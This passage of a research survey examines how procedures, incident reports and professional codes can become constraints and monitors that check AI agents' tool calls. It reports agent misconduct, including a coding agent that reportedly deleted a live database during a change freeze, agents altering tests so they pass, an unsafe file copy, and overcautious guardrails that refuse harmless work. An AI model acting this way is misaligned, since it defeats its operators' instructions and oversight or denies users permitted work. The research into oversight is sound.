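Schabert and Peters also restricted the agent by having a server release one step at a time and wait for a report before releasing the next.

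| Model | Followed the procedure: whole text → one step at a time | Followed it and answered correctly: whole text → one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% |

The small Ministral model gained the most accuracy because it often lost its place in the full text. The other models gained little or none, though the server's log gives an auditor a record of every step. The method cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. It also did badly on some procedures with many branches, where the agent needed to see later steps. On video classification, accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the four models.

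The standard for "followed" is also lenient, since an agent that runs only two of four required checks meets it. When Schabert and Peters required agents to use every expected tool, the result reversed for the two strongest models, with GLM 5 falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. They don't trust the stricter figures either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task needs.

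A third approach leaves the agent free to plan and checks each call from outside. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write rules in LTLf, the temporal logic for traces that end, and compile each one into an automaton that can block a call before it runs. Their predicates cover both the tool the agent calls and the values it enters. One predicate tests whether a field equals a value stored earlier in the session, so a rule can require the account in a transfer to be the one whose owner passed authentication. The order-only formulas that Song and colleagues extracted from regulations can't express this. *MENTOR* uses a similar rule to block any patient registration that differs from the lookup results, and none of its successful runs with that rule contained such a mismatch.

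Xiao and colleagues also separate what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings. In the refund example, the agent must have approval for anything over $100, and it may assume that the approval system returns genuine approvals. If that system is faulty, the checker reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

An outside check can block a wrong call, but it can't make the agent choose the right one. *MENTOR* found that Llama 3.1 kept repeating calls that the program had already blocked. This limit matters because most of the failures in *MANTRA* were missing calls. If an agent skips a required check before issuing a refund, a precondition blocks the refund, which protects the shop but leaves the customer waiting.

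In their experiments, Yu, Yin and colleagues used software that records departures from the procedure without blocking them, because customers change their minds and evidence can arrive in several valid orders. They still recommend firm blocks on irreversible actions. A shop could let the agent look things up in any reasonable order and enforce preconditions only on the refund.

### When the procedure changes

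Companies revise procedures often, and each of these methods creates another copy to update. Suppose the shop raises the limit for refunds without approval from $100 to $150 and changes the prompt but forgets the outside check. When the agent tries to refund $140, the check blocks it. Staff will probably notice this quickly because customers complain. If the shop instead lowers the limit to $50 and makes the same mistake, the old check would still let an $80 refund through without approval. Customers would have no reason to complain, and only the agent's reading of the prompt would prevent the violation.

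Adding the new rule without deleting the old one can be worse. Suppose the shop decides that agents should look up the order first, so that they can use its details to verify the customer. With V for a call to the verification tool and L for a lookup, the old and new rules together are:

¬((¬V) U L) ∧ ¬((¬L) U V)

The old rule forbids a lookup before verification, and the new one forbids verification before a lookup. If the agent makes one call at a time, whichever call comes first breaks a rule, so the agent can never issue a refund. A solver that only tests whether the two rules can both hold won't report a conflict, because a trace with neither call satisfies both rules. The shop also has to check whether any permitted trace ends in a refund.

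Revising a procedure can also undo earlier corrections to an agent's instructions. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) describes an expense procedure with a $250 threshold. A developer corrects the agent's instructions by hand to specify whether exactly $250 counts and which system receives the request. When the company raises the threshold to $300 and a language model regenerates the instructions from the procedure, those corrections disappear. The researchers call this "SOP-skill drift".

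Their remedy is to keep technical details in a separate document that survives each revision and add clarifications of the business rules to the procedure itself. In tests on eight workflows with one language model, the share of regenerated instructions that worked like the developer's version rose from 12% to 58%. Part of this rise may come from a change in scoring, which stopped counting differences that the separate document explained. After three kinds of revision, the saved details already covered 79.5% of the new gaps, so a person still had to fill about one in five.

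A company could instead keep one machine-readable version of its procedures and generate the others from it, so that one update would change them all. SOPBench's English text and the programs by Yu, Yin and colleagues both come from the same coded conditions. The programs' compiler produces all 830 of them in about a tenth of a second, without a language model. Someone would still have to edit the coded version correctly, which staff who can revise the written procedures may not be able to do.

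Neither remedy covers cases that are already open. If a customer asked for an $80 refund on Monday and the limit fell to $50 on Tuesday, the procedure has to state which limit applies, as the addendum to the Korean decree did for firms that had been SMEs under the old rules. The program then needs each case's start date and the version of the procedure that was in force. A trace that starts with the agent's first call on Tuesday may not include either.

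## Can accident and incident reports be turned into constraints?

A written procedure at least lists the steps to take. With an incident report, someone has to infer a rule, which should be strict enough that it would have prevented the incident but should still allow harmless conduct.

A good constraint rejects the trace of the incident and accepts every harmless trace. The report supplies the incident trace but usually contains little about harmless ones. Many formulas reject the incident trace, including one that rejects every trace, so the report alone is usually not enough to choose a good constraint.

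### One copied file and three possible rules

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a coding agent whose user asks it to organize a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies `/etc/passwd`, a Linux file that lists the machine's user accounts, into a temporary folder in the project. The paper counts the copy as an incident because the folder was unprotected, even though the request was innocent and the plan looked reasonable.

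Suppose that people without an account on the machine can open the project folder. Each of these rules would have prevented the copy:

- **Narrow:** never copy `/etc/passwd`.
- **Broad:** never copy a file from a system folder into a user's folder.
- **Reasonable:** never copy a file to a folder where more people can read it, unless the file is on a list of public files.

| What the agent tries to copy | Harmful? | Narrow | Broad | Reasonable |
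|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account list, to the project folder | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| The system's file of scrambled passwords, to the project folder | Yes | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| A private key from the user's own folder, to the project folder | Yes | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| The system's time-zone setting, to the project folder | No | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| The account list, to the administrator's private folder | No | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |

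AIR, the incident-response system that Xiao and colleagues built, generated a rule much like the broad one. As they point out, the rule doesn't affect the copying of ordinary project files. But it blocks two harmless copies in the table and doesn't stop the private key from being copied.

The reasonable rule has an exact form. Let R(x) be the set of people who can read x, and P the list of public files. The agent may copy file f to folder d if:

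R(d) ⊆ R(f) ∨ f ∈ P

A program can check this from the files' permissions. But choosing the rule required knowing who could open the project folder, which the incident description doesn't include. On most Linux machines, every account can read `/etc/passwd`, which no longer contains the passwords. If only accounts on that machine could open the project folder, the copy leaked nothing and the rule would allow it. The rule also covers only copying, so an agent could still cause the same leak by pasting the file's contents into its report.

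### Why crash reports mostly become tests

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses the example of an American crash in which a driver fell asleep, drifted across the centreline of a two-lane road and hit an oncoming car. Traffic law already forbids drifting into the oncoming lane, so the crash suggests no new rule for the sleeping driver. The other driver couldn't avoid the collision, and a rule like "avoid oncoming cars" would be too vague to help. The crash is more useful as a simulation to test what an automated car would do in the other driver's place.

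Most work on crash reports turns them into constraints. *SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024), an early system based on a language model, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract the weather, road layout and vehicle movements from reports by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It then writes constraints that describe the crash rather than forbid it. For example, one requires both vehicles to reach the same point at the same time. A solver finds paths that satisfy the constraints on a road in the simulator, and the driving software under test takes over one of the vehicles.

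*Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts with 387 reports that companies testing automated vehicles had filed in California. It removes rear-end collisions, leaving 180 reports, then groups similar crashes and drops simple ones, leaving 33 starting scenarios. Varying the weather, speeds and other traffic produces 4,373 more. Safa and colleagues' pipeline reads the crash sketch as well as the text. It turns uncertain details into ranges, so each crash yields 2,000 variations.

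| | SoVAR | Txt2Sce | Scenic pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports used to check extraction | 150 | Not stated | 50 |
| Hardest details to extract | Driving actions, 76% correct | Positions of other road users, 88% | Vehicles' behaviour and the rule broken, 97–98% |
| Easiest details to extract | Speed limit, 100% | Type of road user, 98% | Weather and road layout, 100% |
| Software tested | Baidu's Apollo | Autoware | Autoware |
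| Result | 25 collisions, against 4 with random traffic | 1,788 unexpected behaviours, including 179 collisions | 13 rule violations in six scenarios |

The accuracy figures in the last column look best partly because the pipeline uses coarse categories, such as "go forward". The paper's results section gives 97% for the vehicles and 98% for the rule broken, but its abstract swaps the two figures.

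The reported violations also need careful interpretation. Of the 1,788 behaviours in Txt2Sce, 1,143 were jerky or abrupt movements, which may be uncomfortable without being unsafe. SoVAR's tests exposed five types of safety violation by Apollo, but also collisions in which the other car had broken the law. One of the Scenic scenarios reproduces a brake failure that forces the car into a junction. The resulting violation shows that the scenario matches the crash report, but is weak evidence of a fault in Autoware.

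Details missing from a report matter less for a test than for a constraint. Guo and colleagues assume that anything a report omits wasn't crucial, and fill the gap with a default. The Scenic pipeline sets a missing speed to 10 metres per second and assumes that a vehicle with no stated direction was oncoming, because that is the riskiest case. A test based on a wrong guess still tests some other situation, but a constraint based on a guessed speed would impose a limit that the report doesn't support.

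### Hazards from pilots' reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) presents HaGen, which uses about 10,000 of these reports to generate possible hazards. An analyst names an outcome, such as a diverted flight. A language model then lists factors that might contribute to it and describes how they could combine.

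The factors listed in a report are a poor basis for a rule on their own. One report lists icing, darkness, a failed flight control computer and a communication breakdown before an emergency landing. The pilot's account ends by mentioning that the maintenance log already had two entries for the same problem. None of the listed factors suggests a rule against flying with a repeated, unresolved fault, though such a rule might have prevented the emergency.

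HaGen also gives each scenario a plausibility score, which depends on whether past reports contain the same combinations of factors and outcome. For example, if icing and a communication breakdown have each preceded an emergency landing, but never together, two of the three possible combinations have a precedent. A combination that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred a thousand times, so the score doesn't measure how likely the hazard is.

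The best version that used only a language model produced invalid output 13% of the time, for example by giving the wrong outcome. A variant, HaGen+, avoids this by using a search algorithm to choose the factors and the model only to write the account. Mascia and colleagues judge realism by comparing each scenario with the most similar real report among those HaGen had not been given. This favours familiar accidents, so a realistic but new hazard could score badly. The researchers intend the output as candidates for review by safety analysts, who would still have to decide how severe each hazard is and whether it needs a rule.

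### AIR's guardrails and the tasks that produced them

AIR goes further by having the agent write rules itself. People first describe the incidents to look for and how to repair the damage. After each tool call, the agent, which runs on GPT-5, checks whether one of these incidents has happened. If it has, the agent repairs what it can, stops the task and writes a guardrail in plain English. On later tasks, it compares each plan with the guardrails before acting. A language model has to judge whether a plan matches a guardrail, so the guardrails are not strictly machine-checkable constraints.

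Xiao and colleagues ran three kinds of agent on risky tasks in three rounds. The first round began without guardrails, and the agents could add or revise them after each incident.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browsing | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

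The drop is steep, but every round used the same tasks, so the agents faced the same situations that had prompted the guardrails. The coding agent's nine guardrails replaced 54 incidents, an average of six each, so they cover more than single cases. But tasks of the same type in the coding benchmark closely resemble one another. The experiment doesn't show how the guardrails would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

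AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browsing tasks, although the agent completed only eight of the browsing tasks. Those tests counted harmless actions that AIR mistook for incidents, but not harmless plans that the new guardrails blocked. The blocked plans matter because a guardrail that blocked every plan would also bring the incidents down to zero.

The safe household tasks still show how to supply the missing set *G*. Each one closely resembles a dangerous task. For example, putting a potato in the microwave is paired with putting a fork in it. Some of the incident descriptions GPT-5 wrote were as narrow as "put metal fork in microwave", which misses other metal objects. Others were as broad as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which could also apply to the potato.

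### Learning from failures and testing on new tasks

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) drew 15 guardrails from 461 recorded failures of coding agents on 282 tasks, then tested them on 100 other tasks. Each guardrail states when it applies, what it forbids, the exceptions and what to do instead. For example, when a test exposes a bug that the agent must fix, the agent must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task is to correct the test. It should fix the program and rerun the test. Without the exception, the guardrail would also block harmless changes to tests.

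The guardrails are instructions to the agent, and nothing enforces them. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, while successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. If no run counts as both abnormal and successful, the share that was neither grew from 9.3% to 38.3%, so more than two-thirds of the avoided misbehaviour became unfinished work. Dai and Wang name excessive refusal as the main limitation. Every task contained one step designed to provoke a failure, and all the test runs used the same software project, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work.

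*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) learns from user reports that a guardrail allowed something harmful or refused something harmless. Reports of wrong refusals are valuable because they give examples for *G*. A language model turns the reports into broad policies, and the system adds narrower rules where similar cases have different right answers. For instance, coworkers may share information for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need.

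The system uses a broad policy only once it has enough evidence. If later cases have supported the policy s times and contradicted it c times, its confidence is:

Q_δ(Beta(1 + s, 1 + c))

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each accuracy is given the evidence, assuming all accuracies were equally likely beforehand. The true accuracy has a probability δ of being below Q_δ. With δ at 5%, a policy with one confirmation and no contradictions has a Q_δ of √0.05, or about 0.22. Ten confirmations raise this to about 0.76, although the policy has been right every time in both cases.

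On three benchmarks about privacy and harmful requests, LiSA raised the average F1 of a guardrail based on a small Gemini model from 0.818 to 0.962. When Kim and colleagues reversed a fifth of the reports, the score was 0.917 with the confidence check and 0.854 without it. They tested LiSA on cases it hadn't learned from and kept variants of the same scenario together, so these results are better evidence of generalization than AIR's three rounds.

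The reports were simulated, however, and covered the guardrail's mistakes at the end of each simulated day. Real users would miss some of these mistakes, and would probably miss wrong approvals more often than wrong refusals, because people notice at once when a request is blocked but may never find out about a leak that harmed them. As with AIR, LiSA's policies are English sentences that a model has to interpret.

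### What incident databases leave out

In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Knowing only that an AI agent deleted a database isn't enough to write a rule. The rule's author also needs to know whether the agent acted alone, whether somebody approved the commands and whether an attacker was involved.

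Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a database to record such facts. It shares its initials with AIR but has no connection to it. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. They compare their registry with four general databases:

| Database | Main contents | Facts about how the agent failed |
|---|---|---|
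| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm, grouped by incident | Autonomy and causes, in optional fields |
| OECD monitor | Harm, severity, people affected, place | Not required |
| AIAAIC | Risk, harm, sector, governance | Not required |
| MIT tracker | Causes and severity of incidents from the AI Incident Database | Not required |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 events involving agents | Required, or marked as unknown |

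The required facts include who acted, how independently and with what tools, what triggered the event, and what any safeguard did. For the Replit case, the registry records that the agent issued several consequential commands without separate approval for each. One possible constraint would require approval before the agent runs any command that deletes live data. However, the freeze had already forbidden the deletion, so the lack of a check that could stop the agent was a bigger problem than the lack of a rule.

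Even in this registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't describe how safeguards performed, and the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report cases where safeguards worked, although those cases would show what prevents an incident.

The registry doesn't count safe operation either. Suppose that eight of ten reported deletions involved agents with administrator rights. If 80% of agents have these rights, the rights don't appear to increase the risk. If only 20% have them, those agents account for 16 times as many deletions per agent as the others. The ten reports would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether a rule restricting administrator rights would help.

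Percentages within a database can mislead in the same way. Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336 registry events in which a generative AI agent acted. Excluding the ten largest sources raises this to 40%, because some sources mostly publish demonstrations of security flaws. Neither percentage measures how often agents fail.

### Who writes the report

Compulsory reporting reduces some of these gaps, but the account may still come from the company involved. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about the companies' descriptions with facts recorded in separate fields of the same reports. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified this in only seven, although it was instructed to ignore fault. Jang attributes this to how the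 companies frame their accounts.

The descriptions also omit relevant facts. Another field named a police agency for 512 crashes, but at least 237 of those crashes' descriptions didn't mention the police. An airbag deployed in 112 crashes, but at least 20 of their descriptions didn't mention it. SoVAR used a different set of reports, but these omissions cast doubt on its assumption that missing details were unimportant.

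Selecting which reports to use can remove all the evidence for a rule. In the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, automated vehicles were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Other drivers may have followed too closely, or the automated vehicles may have braked abruptly. Jang found no sign of abrupt braking but couldn't rule it out. Ji and colleagues excluded rear-end collisions from their reports, so their scenarios can't test a braking rule against those crashes.

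Hindsight creates a different problem, because whoever writes the rule knows the outcome and may rely on information the agent didn't have. In the earlier example of the bank that paid a fraudster, the agent couldn't have checked a rule like "never pay a fraudster" at the time, but it could have checked whether the supplier's account details had changed the day before. To avoid this problem, Dai and Wang require that the conditions for applying a guardrail be observable before the agent acts.

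### When the rule outlives the problem

A rule can also remain after the failure that prompted it has stopped happening. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures by AI agents working on a personal collection of documents and programs. Of these, 23 led to a written instruction, 38 to a program or setting, and 57 only to a correction of the affected document.

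He then recreated the conditions of five past failures with and without their fixes, three times each. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, finished four of the five tasks. In three of those, the failure never occurred, even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation whenever the automatic check was missing. Keeping the three apparently unnecessary fixes is a disadvantage if they block harmless work or lengthen the agent's instructions.

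However, three clean runs are too few to justify removing a safeguard. A failure that occurs in one run out of five has about a 50% chance of not appearing in three runs (0.8³ = 0.51). Following Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's advice to retest rules and retire obsolete ones would take many more trials for a fault that could delete somebody's files.

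## Can professional codes of conduct be written as rules for agents?

Unlike an incident report, which starts from one failure, a professional code starts from general duties, such as acting in a client's best interests. Somebody has to work out what those duties require in a particular case.

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "do not exceed 50 km/h", defines in advance what counts as a breach. A standard, such as "act in the client's best interests", sets an aim, and someone must later judge from the facts whether the conduct met it.

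Even rules have open texture, meaning that their wording doesn't settle every case. The best-known example is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule banning vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that better drafting can't remove the problem, because nobody can foresee every combination of facts. Nobody has decided whether quiet in the park matters more than a child's fun until a case like the toy car comes up. A standard, such as the "justified substantial doubts" in Germany's hospital rules, is open in this way for most of the cases it covers.

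Professional codes contain both. The table uses the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics, the CFA Institute's standards for investment professionals, and the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which covers brokers' recommendations to ordinary investors. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reprints the CFA Institute's standards in short form.

| Source | Duty | What a program could check |
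|---|---|---|
| CFA Institute | Keep client information confidential unless the law requires disclosure | Whether client data left the firm, but not always whether the law required it |
| CFA Institute | Use reasonable care and judgment to stay independent and objective | Only substitutes, such as a limit on gifts |
| Medical principles | Physicians may choose whom to serve, except in emergencies | Whether the agent turned away a patient whom staff had marked as an emergency |
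| Medical principles | Provide competent care with compassion and respect for dignity | Very little |
| Regulation Best Interest | Eliminate sales contests for specific securities over a limited period | Whether a pay scheme contains such a contest |
| Regulation Best Interest | Act in the customer's best interest when recommending a security | Only substitutes, such as whether the broker disclosed its fees |

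The SEC chose not to define "best interest" in the regulation, so each firm has to decide what it means for its agent.

### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

The most developed method for making such decisions produces SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how ethicists, lawyers, carers, engineers and users can write them together in five stages:

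1. They list the principles that matter for the task, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. They choose a proxy for each principle, meaning something the agent can act on, and connect it to the agent's capabilities. Consent can be a proxy for autonomy, and a robot with voice recognition can ask for it. These connections lead to simple default rules.
3. They look for concerns that each default rule raises.
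4. They identify conflicts between principles and decide which principle matters more in this setting.
5. They add exceptions that begin with "unless", then take the new rule back to stage 3.

Their main example is a robot that helps people dress at home. The default rule, based on respect for autonomy, is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. But the user may be undressed, and people outside could see in. To protect privacy, the group adds an exception that if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. Because a refusal may badly upset some users, the group then adds an exception to that exception, so the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

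| User who asks for open curtains | Default rule | With the "undressed" exception | With both exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Undressed and calm | Opens | Refuses and explains | Refuses and explains |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens | Refuses and explains | Opens |
| Undressed and calm, at night with the lights off | Opens | Refuses and explains | Refuses and explains |

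The last row still looks wrong, because nobody outside can see into a dark room. Townsend and colleagues suggest a further exception for it. If R means that the user asks for open curtains, U that the user is undressed and D that the user is highly distressed, the rule with both exceptions comes to this:

- R ∧ (¬U ∨ D) → open the curtains
- R ∧ U ∧ ¬D → keep them closed and explain

In the language that researchers later designed for SLEEC rules, an exception may or may not state what the agent must do instead. "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" only removes the duty to open them, so a robot that opened them on an undressed user would still satisfy the rule. Rule writers have to state the prohibition separately, and it is easy to leave out.

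New exceptions also need new predicates. To apply the last exception, the robot must recognize high distress from a voice or a face. Townsend and colleagues note that emotion recognition may create a legal duty to inform the user, which leads to another rule. "Highly distressed" also has open texture. If a user were distressed by a painful shoulder, a robot following the rule as written would still open the curtains.

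### How a solver finds faulty rules

Rules written one at a time can conflict. Another rule in the same paper requires the robot to close the curtains when dressing the user, unless the home is on the third floor or above. If that rule applies throughout dressing, and a half-dressed, highly distressed user on the ground floor asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot is required both to open them and to keep them closed.

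*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) finds such faults by translating the rules into logic and using a solver to search for a trace with particular properties.

| Fault | The solver looks for a trace that | The rules are faulty if the solver finds |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that always conflicts with others | Obeys every rule and triggers this one | No such trace |
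| A redundant rule | Obeys all the other rules but breaks this one | No such trace |
| Over-restrictive rules | Obeys every rule and achieves a stated purpose of the system | No such trace |
| Insufficient rules | Obeys every rule but contains a harm that the authors have named | At least one |

A fifth fault, the situational conflict, is harder to find. The rules are compatible in general, but some sequence of events leaves the agent with no lawful next step. The solver searches for moments when prohibitions cover all the time left for a required action, but it misses some less direct conflicts.

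A care robot for people with mild impairments shows why timing matters. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give it these two rules, among others:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

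Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by minute three but may not call before minute four. The researchers resolve this conflict by shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot time to call.

The shorter ban doesn't remove every conflict. If the user falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm sounds, a robot that hasn't yet called must do so within 30 seconds but is banned from calling for one minute. The researchers say the running robot gives the smoke alarm priority, which would resolve the conflict, but their revised rules don't include that priority.

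The solver also found the second rule too restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when help is most urgent. This is the same mistake as treating a missing blood test as a bad result. The repaired rule requires assent only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and watching for a reply.

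When a solver finds a conflict between duties, people still have to decide which one should give way. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that monitors patients' vital signs outdoors. If a patient restricts consent to tracking during monitoring, the solver can identify two conflicting rules. One requires the system to stop, to respect the patient's consent, and the other requires it to continue, to care for the patient.

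### Nine systems and 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tried their solver on nine systems, including the dressing robot, a hospital triage system, a drone that detects tree diseases and a driver-attention monitor. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams, 15 to 39 per system. They reviewed the rules by hand before running the solver.

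| Fault | Genuine | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that always conflicts | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundant rule | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictive rules | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficient rules | 38 | 6 |

The genuine faults add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62, perhaps because someone subtracted the six false alarms from a count that already excluded them. The people who wrote the rules also judged which faults were genuine. They co-authored the paper but did not help develop the solver.

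More than half of the faults were gaps, and every system had at least one. Careful experts had reviewed these rules together, yet the rules still allowed harms that the experts thought worth preventing. To fix the faults, they added 52 rules and 15 new events or measurements, and deleted only nine rules. The solver could find a gap only if somebody had described the harm, so the results don't show how many harms nobody thought of.

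### What language models contribute

A solver treats the name of an action as only a symbol. Suppose one rule requires a robot to mute notifications when its battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person can see that the rules conflict, but the solver misses it because neither rule states that muting notifications blocks the warning.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to propose such connections for the same nine systems. The model proposed 103, and a panel of non-engineers accepted 53. With those added, the solver found 13 more faults, including six rules that could never apply without a conflict. The earlier check had found no rules of this kind because it treated related actions as unrelated. Since the panel accepted only about half of the proposals, people have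 to review every one.

The team also compared ways of writing rules. A lawyer and a doctor followed the staged method without a solver and wrote 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia, with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies among them. A philosopher and a psychologist used the solver as they wrote 26 rules for the same robot, and removed all the faults the solver found. Working with the solver took at least twice as long. The two pairs had different expertise and were again co-authors, so this is weak evidence about how much the solver helped.

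In this work the model suggested facts about the rules' vocabulary, while people wrote and repaired the rules. Feng, Marsso and colleagues left automatic repair to future research. Lawyers and ethicists also struggle to read the traces that a solver gives as evidence of a conflict. A later system, described in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), uses a language model to explain these traces in ordinary English.

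### Testing models against professional codes

These rule sets are for particular machines, and none translates a whole professional code. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of such codes a program could test, using Russian-language codes for physicians, nurses, advocates, notaries, auditors and other professions. Of 745 clauses that a reader classified by hand, 34.2% contained no duty or permission, and another 14.5% were value judgements without definite content. A written answer could breach only 155 of the clauses (20.8%).

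An agent that takes actions as well as writing text could breach more of these clauses. For example, a clause on keeping client money separate applies to transfers rather than wording. The share that a monitor could check from a trace may therefore be higher than 20.8%.

For the benchmark, a program extracted 1,898 clauses from 15 codes and kept 395. It rejected 341 because they were ambiguous or not concrete enough. A language model then wrote 3,433 requests that would lead a professional to breach a clause. One type is for a client statement that gives only totals where the code requires separate items. Each request is paired with a legitimate one set in the same situation, so a model can't score well on both by refusing everything.

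Each of 14 model set-ups answered 279 of the improper requests and their twins. Another language model received the relevant clause and judged whether each answer breached it. The table shows results for seven of the 14 set-ups.

| Model | Answers without a breach | Legitimate twins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.9% | 2.5% |
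| gpt-oss-20b | 35.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.2% | 0.7% |
| YandexGPT 5.1 | 24.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.8% | 0.4% |

Across all 14 set-ups, two-thirds of the answers breached the clause. Warnings were a poor sign of compliance, because 400 of the 551 answers that warned the user without refusing still contained the improper text. Models did best on confidentiality, where 61% of answers avoided a breach, compared with 28% elsewhere. Confidentiality overlaps with the privacy training that models already receive, while duties such as disclosing a conflict of interest are more specific to the profession. The 11 weaker set-ups also complied with prohibitions about twice as often as with obligations (28.7% versus 14.3%), probably because leaving out something required looks like ordinary editing.

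Switching on reasoning made two Qwen models perform worse. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score fell from 63.8% to 42.0% on the requests that both versions answered. With reasoning on, it usually still identified the problem but refused less often.

The models received only the request, not the code, so the scores don't measure how well an agent would follow a clause in its prompt. The panel also included no Claude Opus, GPT-6 or Gemini models, which might do better.

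The human judgements are more direct evidence of open texture. Three specialists decided independently whether answers breached a clause, and all three agreed on 75% of the answers, even after the program had discarded the vaguest clauses. The judging model agreed closely with the final human labels (0.915, where 1 is perfect), but an adjudicator had first settled the specialists' disagreements. An automatic judge can reproduce these settled labels, but they make the clauses look more definite than the specialists found them.

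Similar tests exist in English. *TRIDENT* (2025) ties 2,652 harmful requests to clauses of codes in finance, medicine and law. According to Anichkov and colleagues, it found that open models often hedge and then comply, and that training a model for a profession doesn't by itself make it safer. *ContextAdapt* (2026) draws on 24 documents, including the American Medical Association's code and the conduct rules for English solicitors. All these tests measure models' answers and don't produce constraints that a monitor could run.

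### Can anyone list enough exceptions?

Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can list every exception in advance. They cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules could cover what a person should do in every conceivable situation, and the philosopher John Horty's doubt that anyone could even formulate a fully qualified moral rule, let alone learn or use one. Other philosophers, such as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, think that a finite set of principles can capture moral understanding if each principle refers in general terms to whatever would defeat it. Such general principles give a programmer little help, because a monitor needs the particular exceptions.

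The case for SLEEC rules is more practical. A dressing robot has a limited set of actions, so the people writing its rules need to cover only the situations in which those actions matter. They can stop when another round of exceptions no longer increases their confidence in the rules. Human carers also work with incomplete instructions, and a robot with the curtain rule and its two exceptions is better than one with the rule alone.

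A limited task can still involve a huge number of situations. The dressing robot's 31 rules use 42 measurements. Even if each were only a yes or no, there would be 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, combinations. A solver can search them, but only for harms that somebody has named. It also can't represent a fact that nothing measures. The rules couldn't account for the unconscious user, for example, until the researchers added a measurement of responsiveness. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the field still has no formal test for when a set of exceptions is sufficient.

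Vague terms in the exceptions are another difficulty. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, "the user is distressed" could be true to degree 0.7. This avoids a sharp line between distressed and not distressed, but somebody still has to decide how the robot should weigh that 0.7 against the loss of privacy.

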